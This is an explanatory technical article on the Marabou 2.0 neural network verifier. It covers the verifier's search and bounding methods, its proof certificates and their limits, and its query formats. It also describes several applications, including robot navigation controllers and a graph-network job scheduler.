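# Marabou 2.0, a formal analyzer of neural networks

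## What Marabou 2.0 does and how it reaches an answer

Marabou is an open-source program for neural network verification, the branch of computer science that aims to prove statements about how a trained network behaves over a whole range of inputs. A verifier treats the network as a set of mathematical constraints and analyzes every input in the range at once, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. A typical question is whether changing each pixel of a given photograph by at most some small amount can alter the class that an image classifier assigns to it. Another is whether a collision avoidance network ever advises holding the present course when an intruding aircraft is directly ahead.

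A user gives Marabou a query, which consists of a network and a description of the behaviour to look for, usually the violation of a property that the network should have. In the tutorial slides *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, Isac (2026), one of the developers, describes the problem as determining whether any input satisfies a given input condition while the network's output breaks a given output condition. If such an input exists, Marabou answers SAT, short for satisfiable, and returns the input as a counterexample. If none exists, it answers UNSAT, which is usually the result the user wants because it means the property holds for every input that meets the input condition.

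A network's non-linear steps make it difficult to analyze. Most of a network consists of weighted sums, which linear programming (LP) handles well even in large numbers. The sums are separated by activation functions, most often the ReLU, max(0, x). A ReLU has two phases. It is active when it passes its input through unchanged and inactive when it outputs 0. Once the phase of every ReLU is known, the query becomes linear and easy to solve. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases, and the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. Marabou is designed to avoid checking most of the combinations.

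### From Reluplex to version 2.0

The approach began with *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, to networks with ReLUs. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs values that fall outside their bounds, until all of them fit or it establishes that they cannot. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It repairs out-of-bounds values first and mismatched ReLUs afterwards. It makes a case split only after repairing the same ReLU five times, dividing the query into one sub-query where that ReLU is active and one where it is inactive.

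Katz and colleagues expected that most ReLUs would never need a split. This held for 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, taken from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often narrowed the possible values enough to settle all the others. These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had verified.

The first Marabou, in 2019, was a from-scratch reimplementation of Reluplex, with its own linear programming engine and a limited ability to reason about the network as a whole. Version 2.0 is not a second rewrite of that kind. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, describe a program that its developers had redesigned over several years, until the 2019 description no longer gave an accurate account of it. Wu and colleagues presented the new description at the Computer Aided Verification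 conference in Montreal in July 2024. It lists seven changes:

- a new build and test system
- an optimized core architecture
- an improved decision procedure and improved methods for bounding neuron values
- support for more activation functions
- proof production for UNSAT answers
- additional input formats
- a more powerful Python interface

### Preparing a query

A very small query can show the main stages. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs, h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x − 0.5), and one output, y = h1 − 2·h2. The query asks whether y can be at least 0.6. The output is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Since y never reaches 0.6, the correct answer is UNSAT, but a program has to find this without plotting the function.

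Every query first passes through a preprocessor, which, among other things, adds auxiliary variables so that later case splits require less computation. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) explain how this works for ReLUs in *PICID*, a later verifier built on Marabou. For a ReLU with input b and output f, the preprocessor adds a variable a = f − b, which can never be negative. Marabou can then fix the ReLU in its active phase by adding only the upper bound a ≤ 0, or in its inactive phase by adding f ≤ 0. Without the auxiliary variable, the active case would need a new equation, f = b, and the simplex engine has to recompute its table of equations from scratch whenever an equation is added. Wu and colleagues (2024) report that avoiding this cut the engine's running time by more than half. It also saves considerable memory, because the program no longer stores a copy of the whole table at every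 split.

The preprocessor also propagates bounds. It repeatedly uses the known ranges of variables to work out what the constraints imply for the others. If a ReLU's input turns out to be always positive or always negative, the preprocessor replaces the ReLU with a linear constraint. This pass could take up much of the running time in the first Marabou, but a better data structure has made it about 60 times faster. Finally, the preprocessor merges variables that are always equal and removes constants, keeping a map of the old numbering so that it can translate any counterexample back to the original variables.

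Bound propagation alone can refute the small query if it works backwards from the output. Since h1 = y + 2·h2, the condition y ≥ 0.6 forces h1 to be at least 0.6. A ReLU with a positive output must be active, a rule already present in Reluplex, so x is also at least 0.6. Then h2 is at least 0.1, which raises the lower bound on h1 and x to 0.8. This in turn raises the lower bound on h2 to 0.3 and on h1 to 1.2. But h1 cannot exceed 1, so propagation refutes the query before any search begins. The explanation below omits this backward step so that the example reaches the later stages.

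### Bounding the network as a whole

The next component, the network-level reasoner, works with the layered structure of the network. Marabou infers this structure from the constraints, so the user does not have to supply it. If the inference fails, Marabou skips this component. Version 2.0 offers seven analyses: interval bound propagation, symbolic bound propagation, DeepPoly/CROWN, LP-based tightening, forward-backward analysis, tightening by mixed-integer linear programming (MILP, in which some variables must be whole numbers), and iterative propagation. The last four need an external LP solver.

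Interval propagation is the crudest of these methods. In the example, it finds that h1 lies between 0 and 1 and h2 between 0 and 0.5, and concludes that y is at most 1. That bound comes from setting h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 together, which no input can produce.

DeepPoly/CROWN, the default analysis, tracks how neurons depend on one another. It bounds each neuron from above and below by a linear function of earlier neurons, then substitutes backwards until only the inputs remain. Here the upper line for h1 is (x + 1)/2. For h2 the method must use a single lower line, and its usual rule picks the flat one, h2 ≥ 0. The result is y ≤ (x + 1)/2, which again allows y = 1. This is no tighter than the bound from plain intervals, though tracking the dependence generally gives tighter bounds on deeper networks.

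A linear program can use several lines at once. It replaces each ReLU with a relaxation, a looser set of linear constraints that allows everything the ReLU allows and possibly more. For a ReLU whose input b lies between a negative l and a positive u, the standard choice is a triangle:

f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, and f ≤ u·(b − l)/(u − l)

With these constraints, the largest possible y is 0.75. It occurs at x = 0.5, where the triangle allows h1 to reach 0.75 although its true value is 0.5. If the bound had been below 0.6, Marabou could have answered UNSAT immediately, because a relaxation never excludes a real behaviour. A bound of 0.75 is inconclusive, so Marabou has to search.

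### The search and DeepSoI

Isac draws the search as a loop. An LP solver looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints. If there are none, the branch is UNSAT. Otherwise, Marabou checks the values against the true activation functions. If they pass, they are a counterexample. If they fail, Marabou performs a case split, which creates two smaller problems. The splits form a tree, and the query is UNSAT only if every leaf is. The network-level reasoner runs again at each new node because a split usually tightens bounds elsewhere.

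Left at that, the loop would split far too often, because an LP solver has no reason to prefer values that respect the ReLUs. Reluplex dealt with this by repairing ReLUs one at a time. Its weakness, as Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, point out, is that a repair can break the linear constraints again, so that the procedure goes round in circles until a split interrupts it. Their replacement, DeepSoI, stays inside the relaxation and measures how far the current values are from satisfying the ReLUs. For one ReLU with input b and output f, the error is

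E = min(f − b, f)

and the cost is the sum of E over all the ReLUs in the network. Inside the triangle neither term can be negative. The error is zero exactly when f = b or f = 0, in other words when the ReLU holds. A point with zero cost is therefore a real counterexample.

The "min" makes this cost awkward to minimize directly, so DeepSoI chooses one of the two terms for each ReLU, which leaves a linear cost that an LP solver can minimize. Each combination of choices is called a phase pattern, and there are usually too many to try them all, so DeepSoI searches them with a random walk. At each step it picks a ReLU, swaps its term for the other one and solves the linear program again. It always accepts a move that lowers the cost. It accepts a move that raises the cost with probability exp(−β × increase), which lets it escape local minima; Wu and colleagues (2022) set β to 10. The walk stops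 when the cost reaches zero or when it has rejected a set number of moves, two in their experiments. It can also stop with the answer UNSAT after trying every pattern, but that is realistic only for tiny networks.

In the example, every point that the relaxation allows has x between 0.2 and 0.6, so DeepSoI starts with h1 in its active phase. The smallest cost it can find is 0.1, at x = 0.5, h1 = 0.6 and h2 = 0, and all of the error is in h1, which should be 0.5. Swapping the term for h2 leaves the minimum at 0.1. Swapping the term for h1 raises it to 0.6, and DeepSoI would accept that swap less than 1% of the time. None of the four patterns reaches zero. Checking all four could settle the query here, but in a network of realistic size DeepSoI would stop the walk without a solution and Marabou would split.

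The walk leaves behind useful information about where to split. For every ReLU, DeepSoI keeps a running average of how much the cost changed whenever it proposed swapping that ReLU's term, and Marabou splits on the one with the highest average. In the example a swap of h1 moves the cost by 0.5 and a swap of h2 moves it by nothing, so h1 is the obvious choice. (A real run would not trust this estimate so early. Near the top of the tree, Wu and colleagues (2022) use a fixed ordering until the averages have had time to settle.)

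Marabou then splits on h1. In the active case, x is at least 0 and h1 equals x, so the relaxation now gives y ≤ 0.5. In the inactive case, h1 is 0, so y = −2·h2, which is at most 0. Both bounds are below 0.6, so both leaves are UNSAT, and Marabou can conclude that the query is UNSAT without deciding the phase of h2.

DeepSoI has replaced Reluplex as the default procedure at each node of the search. Wu and colleagues (2024) justify the switch on the grounds that DeepSoI performs consistently better and has been proved to converge to a satisfying assignment if one exists. The proof holds only in the limit, and the 2022 paper gives no guarantee about the speed of convergence. The practical evidence is more persuasive. On 990 test queries, adding DeepSoI to an otherwise identical search raised the number solved within an hour from 463 to 711.

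When the 2024 version finds that a combination of phases is impossible, it backtracks, but it lacks the full clause learning of modern logic solvers, which record the contradiction as a rule and use it to prune other branches. Wu and colleagues were already working on adding this in 2024, partly through new data structures that automatically save and restore the search state. Isac and colleagues have since combined Marabou with CaDiCaL, a solver for purely logical problems, to learn such rules within a single query.

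In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) carry the rules over from one query to the next. This is safe when the new query is stricter than the old one. For instance, if no input with h1 active can bring y to 0.6, none can bring it to 0.7, and a solver that has recorded that both branches are ruled out can answer the second query at once. Their version of Marabou ran up to 1.9 times faster on sequences of related queries.

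### Other routes to an answer

By default, Marabou runs on a single thread with its own simplex engine. Users can instead connect it to Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, which the developers recommend for speed in the *Marabou* README. Gurobi can solve the linear programs in DeepSoI and in several of the bounding analyses. Marabou also has a MILP mode, in which it preprocesses the query, tightens the bounds and then passes the entire problem to Gurobi.

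Neither search did better on every network in the 2022 experiments. On one digit-recognition network, a MILP encoding solved 77 of 90 queries and DeepSoI solved 70. On a network for steering aircraft along a taxiway, the MILP encoding solved only 40 of 90, while DeepSoI solved 71.

Marabou can use more processors in two ways. One is the split-and-conquer mode, which divides the query into independent sub-queries and gives each a time limit. If a sub-query runs out of time, Marabou divides it again and gives the parts a longer limit. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) describes the general form of this method. Marabou can divide a query by splitting the range of an input. In an example from *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), a query with an input between 0 and 4 becomes one sub-query with that input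 between 0 and 2 and another with it between 2 and 4. Splitting on inputs works well only when there are few of them, so by default Marabou does this for networks with at most ten inputs and splits on activation functions for networks with more.

In the simpler portfolio mode, every thread works on the same query with a different random seed. Because DeepSoI is a random walk, one thread may happen to reach an answer sooner than the others. The README recommends this mode for fewer than about 30 threads.

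Sigmoid and Tanh are smooth curves, so no finite number of case splits makes them linear. Marabou has a mode for them based on counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which encloses each curve between straight lines and solves the resulting query. An UNSAT answer also holds for the real network, because the whole curve lies between the lines. A SAT answer may be spurious, so Marabou checks the proposed values against the true curve. If they do not fit, it adds tighter lines that exclude them and solves again.

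In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), Wu, Tagomori and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers under simulated shear and fog. They increased the disturbance in steps of 0.02 until the verifier could no longer prove robustness within 20 minutes, and compared the result with a Marabou search that kept its first set of lines throughout. They concluded that refinement made the reasoning about sigmoids more precise.

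### Where the search is complete

Marabou 2.0 accepts twelve types of non-linear constraint, up from two in the first version. The preprocessor and the network-level reasoner handle all of them. The search with case splits is complete for eight of them, meaning it will reach a definite answer given enough time and memory. The table groups the twelve types by the support Wu and colleagues (2024) list for each.

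| Constraint types | Complete search | Encoding for Gurobi | Refinement mode | Proof certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, Leaky ReLU, Max, absolute value, Sign, either-or combinations of linear constraints | yes | exact or relaxed | no | yes |
| Round, Clip | yes | exact or relaxed | no | no |
| Sigmoid, Tanh | no | relaxed only | yes | no |
| Softmax, products of two variables | no | relaxed only | no | no |

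For the four types in the lower half, Marabou can still prove a property if the relaxation is tight enough to rule out every violation. Otherwise, the query may stay undecided however long the program runs. This matters most for Softmax and products of variables, which have no refinement mode. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, use both in every attention layer.

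## Proof certificates and the errors they can and cannot catch

A user can easily check a SAT answer from Marabou by running the counterexample through the network and seeing whether the output violates the property. An UNSAT answer is harder to check because it rules out a counterexample anywhere in a continuous range of inputs, so there is no single input to test. If a bug or accumulated rounding errors cause Marabou to answer UNSAT wrongly, the answer looks the same as a correct one.

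Marabou 2.0 can write a proof certificate for an UNSAT answer, and a much simpler program can check the certificate. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, developed the method and knew of no earlier network verifier that produced proofs. They also explain why the certificates can be very large. Verification is NP-complete, so a SAT answer always has a short proof, but UNSAT answers all have short proofs only if NP equals coNP, which is a major open question in complexity theory.

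### Proving that linear constraints conflict

The certificates rest on the Farkas lemma, a classical result about systems of linear constraints. Marabou writes the linear part of a query as

A·V = 0, with l ≤ V ≤ u

where V is the list of variables, each row of A is one equation, and l and u hold the lower and upper bounds. The lemma states that exactly one of two things is true. Either some V satisfies all the constraints, or there is a vector w, with one number for each equation, such that w·A·V is negative for every V within the bounds. The two cannot both hold, since a solution would make A·V zero and therefore w·A·V zero as well.

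To check such a vector, a program multiplies each equation by its entry in w and adds the results to get a single equation of the form c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … = 0. The program then computes the left side's largest possible value, using the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. If that value is below zero, the constraints conflict.

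The small query from the previous section, whether y = h1 − 2·h2 can reach 0.6, is an example. Marabou splits on h1. In the active case, h1 = x, and adding h2 ≥ 0 to h2 ≥ x − 0.5 gives 2·h2 ≥ x − 0.5, so y is at most 0.5. In the inactive case, h1 = 0 and h2 ≥ 0, so y is at most 0.

In Marabou's form the query has four equations:

1. h1 − 2·h2 − y = 0
2. x − b − c = 0
3. h1 − x − a1 = 0
4. h2 − b − a2 = 0

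Here b is the input of the second ReLU, c is a constant whose bounds are both 0.5, and a1 and a2 are the auxiliary variables from preprocessing, which are never negative. The active case adds the bound a1 ≤ 0. Its proof vector is (1, −1, −1, 1), which combines the equations into

a1 − h2 − a2 + c − y = 0

The left side is at most 0 − 0 − 0 + 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so it can never be zero. The inactive case adds h1 ≤ 0, and the vector (1, 0, 0, 0) is enough because it selects the first equation, whose left side is at most −0.6.

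### The proof tree

A full certificate is a tree with the same shape as the search. The root represents the original query, each branch point represents a case split, and each leaf holds a proof vector for its sub-query. The example's tree has a root and two leaves.

Larger proofs also need lemmas, because Marabou uses the ReLUs to tighten bounds and no combination of linear equations can justify that step. For instance, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. The lemma for this step contains a proof vector for the first bound and the name of the rule that yields the second. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list. Once it accepts a lemma, the new bound holds at that node and everywhere below it.

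Marabou builds the proof vectors as it runs. The simplex method only multiplies equations by numbers and adds them, so every equation it derives is a linear combination of the original ones, and Marabou can record the coefficients. A run may tighten bounds many thousands of times, and storing a separate proof for each step would use too much memory, so Marabou keeps just two vectors per variable, one justifying the current lower bound and one the current upper bound. When a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, subtracting the lower-bound vector from the upper-bound vector gives the proof vector for the leaf.

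The checker walks through the proof tree, confirming at each branching that the children cover both phases of a ReLU in the query, and then checks the lemmas and the leaves. It does not search or choose where to split. Its arithmetic uses no division, which makes rounding errors less of a problem.

### The first certificates

Isac and colleagues (2022) tested proof production, which applies only to UNSAT answers, on 180 queries, four for each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou answered UNSAT on 113 queries and produced a certificate for each. The certificates had over 1.46 million leaves in total, and Marabou's own checker accepted all but 77. It accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 queries. Most of the other 16 had only a few rejected leaves, but one had many, and Isac and colleagues suspect that this query is inherently unstable numerically.

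When the proof checker rejects a leaf, either the UNSAT answer is wrong or only the proof vector is. The general-purpose SMT solver cvc5 found all 77 rejected leaves to be UNSAT, in under 20 seconds each, so the answers were right and only the certificates were slightly wrong. But cvc5 is no substitute for Marabou on whole queries. In later preliminary tests by Isac and colleagues for PICID, the verifier built on Marabou, cvc5 did not solve any ACAS Xu query within two hours.

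Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. This understates the full slowdown from producing proofs, because proof production did not yet support many of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds, and the experiments ran with those methods switched off.

### Smaller proofs

Memory was a bigger obstacle than time. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) reran the 180 ACAS Xu queries with a 16 GB memory limit, and 57 ran out of memory. The average proof contained about 302,000 vectors, and most of these belonged to unnecessary lemmas that Marabou had recorded.

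The method starts from a leaf and works backwards. The leaf's vector relies on one bound for each variable in the combined equation, so the only lemmas needed are those behind these bounds and any lemmas they rely on in turn. The program can delete the rest.

A second step uses slack in the proof to remove more lemmas. The inactive leaf in the example reaches −0.6, but any total below zero would suffice. If a lemma had lowered that total by only 0.2, the proof would still work with the looser original bound, and the program could remove the lemma. It starts with the lemmas that contribute least and continues until the slack runs out. A variant starts with the lemmas that depend on the most others.

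Across six sets of benchmarks, the variant made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It slowed verification by 7% to 20% on five of the sets and made no real difference on the sixth. On ACAS Xu, using the backwards analysis alone worked best. Queries no longer ran out of memory, and the number of UNSAT answers within the limits rose from 82 to 107.

### Learning from a contradiction

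The same backwards analysis can also shorten the search. A leaf's proof usually relies on only some of the case splits above it. If a contradiction twenty splits deep depends on only two of the choices, clause learning needs to record only a rule, called a conflict clause, that those two cannot occur together, whatever the other eighteen are.

Suppose Marabou had split the example on h2 first and h1 second. The two proof vectors above would still work, and neither uses the phase of h2. After the first half of the search, they would therefore rule out both the active and inactive phases of h1, and the solver could return UNSAT without searching the second half.

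PICID derives its clauses in this way. In tests on four sets of benchmarks, Isac and colleagues found it 2.3 to 5 times faster on UNSAT queries than a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. On SAT queries, it ranged from somewhat slower to almost three times faster. Each clause comes with its own proof, so the speedup does not reduce reliability.

### Trusting the checker

A certificate is only as reliable as the program that checks it. Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could in principle make the same kind of rounding error as Marabou.

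Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote the checker in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. Imandra calculates with exact numbers and let them prove theorems about the code that runs. They proved the central step, that if the checker accepts a proof vector, the linear constraints have no solution. They also proved several facts about the tree, such as properties of the case splits, but left a proof of the whole checker for later, so users still have to trust parts of the code that handle splits and lemmas. The new checker is also slower than the old one. According to Isac and colleagues, it does not support basic optimizations that verifiers use, which restricts it to small networks.

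PICID instead writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, and an existing program called Carcara checks them. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it uses exact arithmetic, has far less code than PICID, and was written by different developers. But checking is slow. On ACAS Xu, PICID took about 10 minutes on average to reach an UNSAT answer on 16 cores, and Carcara then took about 17 minutes to check the proof on a single core. Eleven of the 110 proofs exceeded the time or memory limit.

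These tests also produced the clearest case of a proof certificate exposing a wrong answer. PICID answered UNSAT on a query for which Marabou found a counterexample. The query came from a set of networks that serve as safety certificates for control systems. PICID checks each proof vector before recording it and leaves a marked hole in the proof if the check fails. The proof of the wrong answer had such holes, which showed where in the search the error might be. On two other queries from the same set, PICID's checks found no problem, but Carcara rejected the proofs.

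### What the certificates leave out

More than 99% of the proofs that PICID generated were valid, but some of its UNSAT answers had no proof. Neither Marabou nor PICID can certify preprocessing, which happens before proof production begins. If the preprocessor settles a query by itself, there is no certificate, as with 54 of the 558 UNSAT answers that PICID gave in its single-threaded runs. The small example would also have no certificate, because bound propagation can refute it before any search. For all other queries, the proof starts from the preprocessed version, so a preprocessing mistake would go unnoticed.

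The proofs also do not cover Marabou's default DeepPoly/CROWN analysis. Certifying it would require proving each relaxation correct, which Isac and colleagues (2025) list as future work. A user who wants a certificate has to give up some of the methods that make verifiers fast. NeuralSAT, a rival that uses such methods, gave 135 UNSAT answers on the ACAS Xu queries, compared with 95 for single-threaded PICID. But only 58 of NeuralSAT's proofs passed its checker, which uses floating-point arithmetic, while Carcara fully confirmed 94 of PICID's.

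Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a way to certify another shortcut, replacing the network with a smaller one. A tool called CORA merges neurons that have similar ranges and adds their possible effect to the next layer as an interval. In their example, this removes three neurons and adds a term to the output that can take any value between −0.55 and −0.45. The certificate has two parts. Marabou proves that the small network has no counterexample, and a separate proof shows, layer by layer, that the small network's possible outputs include all those of the original. Elboher and colleagues worked out the rules for the second part but had not yet implemented or tested the method.

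The deployed network also rounds at every step, whereas a certificate applies to a mathematical network that calculates with exact real numbers. Isac and colleagues (2025) note that verifiers in general assume an ideal implementation. A valid certificate therefore rules out rounding errors in Marabou's search, but it does not show that the network will behave the same way on a particular chip.

Marabou's answers are least protected on networks that its proof system does not cover. A version of Marabou entered in the annual verification competition gave unsound answers on vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from attention layers. Gurobi, the external optimizer, had reported "Infeasible" on problems where counterexamples were expected. Certificates could not have caught this, because Marabou produces no proofs for the softmax functions and products of variables in attention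 layers. Its proof vectors also come from its own simplex engine, so an answer that depends on Gurobi's result has no vector for a checker to test. A wrong UNSAT answer on such a network is discovered only if someone finds a counterexample by other means.

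## How users state problems, and what Marabou has been used for

A proof certificate can confirm that a query has no solution, but not that the query expresses what the user wanted to know. That part is up to the user, and the simplest way to state a query is with two files, one for the network and one for the property. Isac passes both to Marabou in a single command:

```
./Marabou network.onnx property.vnnlib
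```

Marabou reads networks in ONNX, a common file format for trained networks, and properties in VNN-LIB, a text format for conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. It also reads an older property format of its own and two older network formats, NNet and TensorFlow's protobuf files. Wu and colleagues (2024) expected to phase out those two network formats. A separate query format stores the network and the property together as one list of constraints. Options at the end of the command line turn on features such as split-and-conquer (`--snc`) or proof production (`--prove-unsat`), though these two do not work together.

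The C++ and Python interfaces accept the same files and also let users add constraints one at a time. For the small network in the earlier example, the question of whether y can reach 0.6 takes a few lines of Python (import lines omitted):

```python
net = Marabou.read_onnx("small.onnx")
x, y = net.inputVars[0], net.outputVars[0]
net.addConstraint(Var(x[0]) >= -1)
net.addConstraint(Var(x[0]) <= 1)
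net.addConstraint(Var(y[0]) >= 0.6)
net.solve()
```

The last constraint encodes the violation. A user who instead enters the desired property, y < 0.6, will interpret the answer backwards.

The user could also build this network without a file, using five variables (x, b, h1, h2 and y), two equations (b = x − 0.5 and y = h1 − 2·h2) and two ReLU constraints, one linking x to h1 and one linking b to h2. Marabou can usually infer the layers from these equations and constraints.

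### Problems that do not fit in standard files

Writing constraints by hand is more work, but many problems did not fit the first version of VNN-LIB, which assumed a single network with one input and one output. For example, showing that raising an input never lowers the output requires a query with two copies of the network, linked by the constraints x ≤ x′ and y > y′. Other properties concern neurons inside the network. In Marabou, a user can require a particular ReLU to be active by setting the lower bound of its input to 0.

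Users of VNN-LIB 1.0 worked around the limit by merging several networks into one ONNX file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that the merged file differs from the one run in practice, and that a verifier cannot reuse results about one copy of a network when analyzing another.

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version on 14 December 2025. A query can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can refer to hidden layers. It can also mark two networks as identical, or as having the same structure but different weights, which is useful for comparing a network before and after retraining.

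Version 2.0 also has a formal grammar and a mathematical definition of what each query means. Users must specify the type of number each query uses. The new type `real` explicitly allows a verifier to ignore the deployed network's rounding, as Marabou does. By choosing it, the user accepts that the answer may be wrong for that network.

The VNN-LIB 2.0 format spread quickly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that every benchmark in the main track came with a version in this format. Marabou was not among the 13 tools that took part, and Marabou's VNN-LIB parser, which Wu and colleagues described in 2024, predates VNN-LIB 2.0.

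Users still need to write some constraints by hand with VNN-LIB 2.0, because it relies on ONNX files to describe networks, and some networks are hard to store in that format. Wu and colleagues (2024) give two examples, graph neural networks, which take graphs as input, and quantized networks, which replace decimal arithmetic with whole numbers to run on small devices. Users can encode quantized networks in Marabou with its Round and Clip constraints.

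### Endless loops in a robot controller

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues used linked copies of a network to study behaviour over time. They checked 780 controllers for the Turtlebot 3, a small research robot that had to reach a target without a map. Each controller's nine inputs are seven laser distance readings and the angle and distance to the target. Two layers of 16 ReLUs lead to three outputs, which score a step forward and 30° turns to the left and right. Earlier work had used 64 neurons per layer, but 16 performed about as well and made verification faster. Every controller had succeeded in at least 96% of its training runs.

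These controllers always respond to the same input in the same way, so a robot that returns to an earlier state will repeat its actions forever. The query for finding such loops contains k copies of the controller, with constraints that link each copy's inputs to those of the previous copy. In general, these links are hard to write, because without a map nothing determines what the sensors will detect after a move.

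Amir and colleagues considered only turns on the spot, and spaced the sensors 30° apart to match the turning angle. If the readings from left to right are l1 to l7 and the robot turns right, the next readings are l2 to l8, and only l8 is new. A right turn followed by a left turn brings the robot back to its starting position, so two copies of the network are enough to find a robot that swings back and forth. A full circle takes 12 turns and therefore 12 copies, which contain 384 ReLUs in total.

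Marabou found a back-and-forth loop in 619 of the 780 controllers. It also found that 752 would sometimes drive into an obstacle when they could have turned away. Only two controllers passed all six checks, which covered three kinds of collision and three kinds of loop. Tests on a physical robot confirmed that controllers that had failed checks behaved badly, for example by getting stuck in loops.

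For comparison, Amir and colleagues ran a gradient attack, which repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that most favours the wrong action. The attack found 1,421 collision violations, while Marabou found 2,126. Wu and colleagues (2024) write that such attacks also miss loops, but the 2022 comparison covers only collisions.

The queries counted an action as chosen only if its score beat the others by a set margin, so a controller that passed the checks could still make the same mistake by a smaller margin. For collisions, the set margin was larger than the actual gap between scores in 75% of sampled decisions. About 29% of the full-circle queries went unanswered, nearly all because they reached the 12-hour limit. The study did not cover loops in which the robot also moves forward.

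### Gaming a job scheduler

Decima is a graph neural network that decides which computation a shared computing cluster should run next. It represents each job as a graph of stages, passes information along the edges, and scores every stage that is ready to run. The stage with the highest score runs first. In *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) asked whether Decima is strategy-proof, meaning that users cannot get their jobs scheduled sooner by exaggerating the work involved.

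Each query starts from a state in which Decima would pick another user's job over a given waiting job. The waiting job's owner may multiply its stated duration and number of tasks by up to 20, and the query is whether any such values give one of the job's stages the top score. To encode the queries, Wu, Barrett and colleagues wrote out every round of message passing as ordinary network layers. The resulting network has 140 layers, with a median of 5,845 activation functions for five jobs and 10,997 for ten.

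They report 257 proofs, 20 counterexamples and 28 undecided queries. (These add up to 305, although they give the total as 298.) The counterexamples show that Decima is not always strategy-proof. Exaggerating might also pay off later, so they checked sequences of five decisions. Of 30 such queries, they proved the property for 22 and found counterexamples for 8.

Each proof covers one starting state, with a fixed set of jobs and no new arrivals. Wu, Barrett and colleagues chose states in which two jobs were nearly tied, so the results do not show how often users could cheat in practice. They tested a copy of Decima that they had trained themselves using the original training procedure, not one running in a data centre.

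Marabou's role in the study is not entirely clear. The 2022 paper names Gurobi as the solver for queries that the bounding methods could not settle, but Wu and colleagues (2024) credit Marabou with the verification and say its Python interface made it possible to encode Decima by hand.

### Explanations with a proof

Marabou can also help explain a network's decision by finding a set of input features, such as pixels, that are enough to determine the output. *VeriX* (2022) describes a procedure that calls a verifier once for each feature to check whether the prediction can change if that feature and all those already ruled out vary by up to a chosen amount while the rest stay fixed. If the result is UNSAT, the procedure rules the feature out. If it is SAT, the feature becomes part of the explanation, and the counterexample shows a change that would alter the prediction.

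Suppose a network has three inputs and raises an alarm whenever the first two add up to at least 1. The third input has no effect. All three inputs are currently 1, and each can fall as low as 0.

1. If only the first input varies, the sum stays at 1 or more, so the procedure rules the first input out.
2. If the first and second inputs both vary, the sum can fall to 0, so the second becomes part of the explanation.
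3. If the first and third inputs vary, the alarm stays on, so the procedure rules out the third.

The explanation is the second input alone. If the procedure had started with the second input, the explanation would have been the first input instead. An explanation found this way contains no unnecessary features, but it may not be the only one.

The number of queries grows with the number of features, so large images require a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues (2024) report that researchers have applied methods of this kind to networks for vision, language and robot navigation. The proof covers only changes up to the chosen size around one input, so a bigger change to a pixel outside the explanation could still alter the result. The proof also does not show that the prediction is correct, since the procedure explains right and wrong predictions alike.

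### Realistic changes to an image

Many robustness proofs allow every pixel to change by a small amount, which poorly describes fog or a tilted camera. Users can write some realistic changes, such as uniform haze or a shift in brightness, as linear constraints on the pixels and add them directly to a query.

For more complicated changes, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues used a second network, a generative model trained to imitate the change. Their query loads both networks and feeds the generator's output into the classifier. The verifier then checks whether any permitted input to the generator leads to a different classification. The experiments with shear and fog described earlier used this method.

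An UNSAT answer covers only images the generator can produce. If the generator imitates fog badly, the proof has little bearing on real fog, and Marabou cannot detect the problem.

### Industrial studies

The four studies above are research demonstrations. Liu, Cofer and Osipychev used Marabou in a 2023 study of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, presented at the NASA Formal Methods Symposium. Wu and colleagues (2024) cite the study as one of the research community's uses of the tool, not as part of certifying an aircraft.

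VeriFIRE, a more clearly industrial project, is a collaboration between the Hebrew University and Elbit Systems, a company developing an airborne wildfire detector. The first report on the project, *veriFIRE* (Amir, Freund and colleagues, 2022), reports that potential clients had little interest in robustness to small pixel changes. They wanted to know that if the system detects a small fire, it will also detect a stronger one in the same scene.

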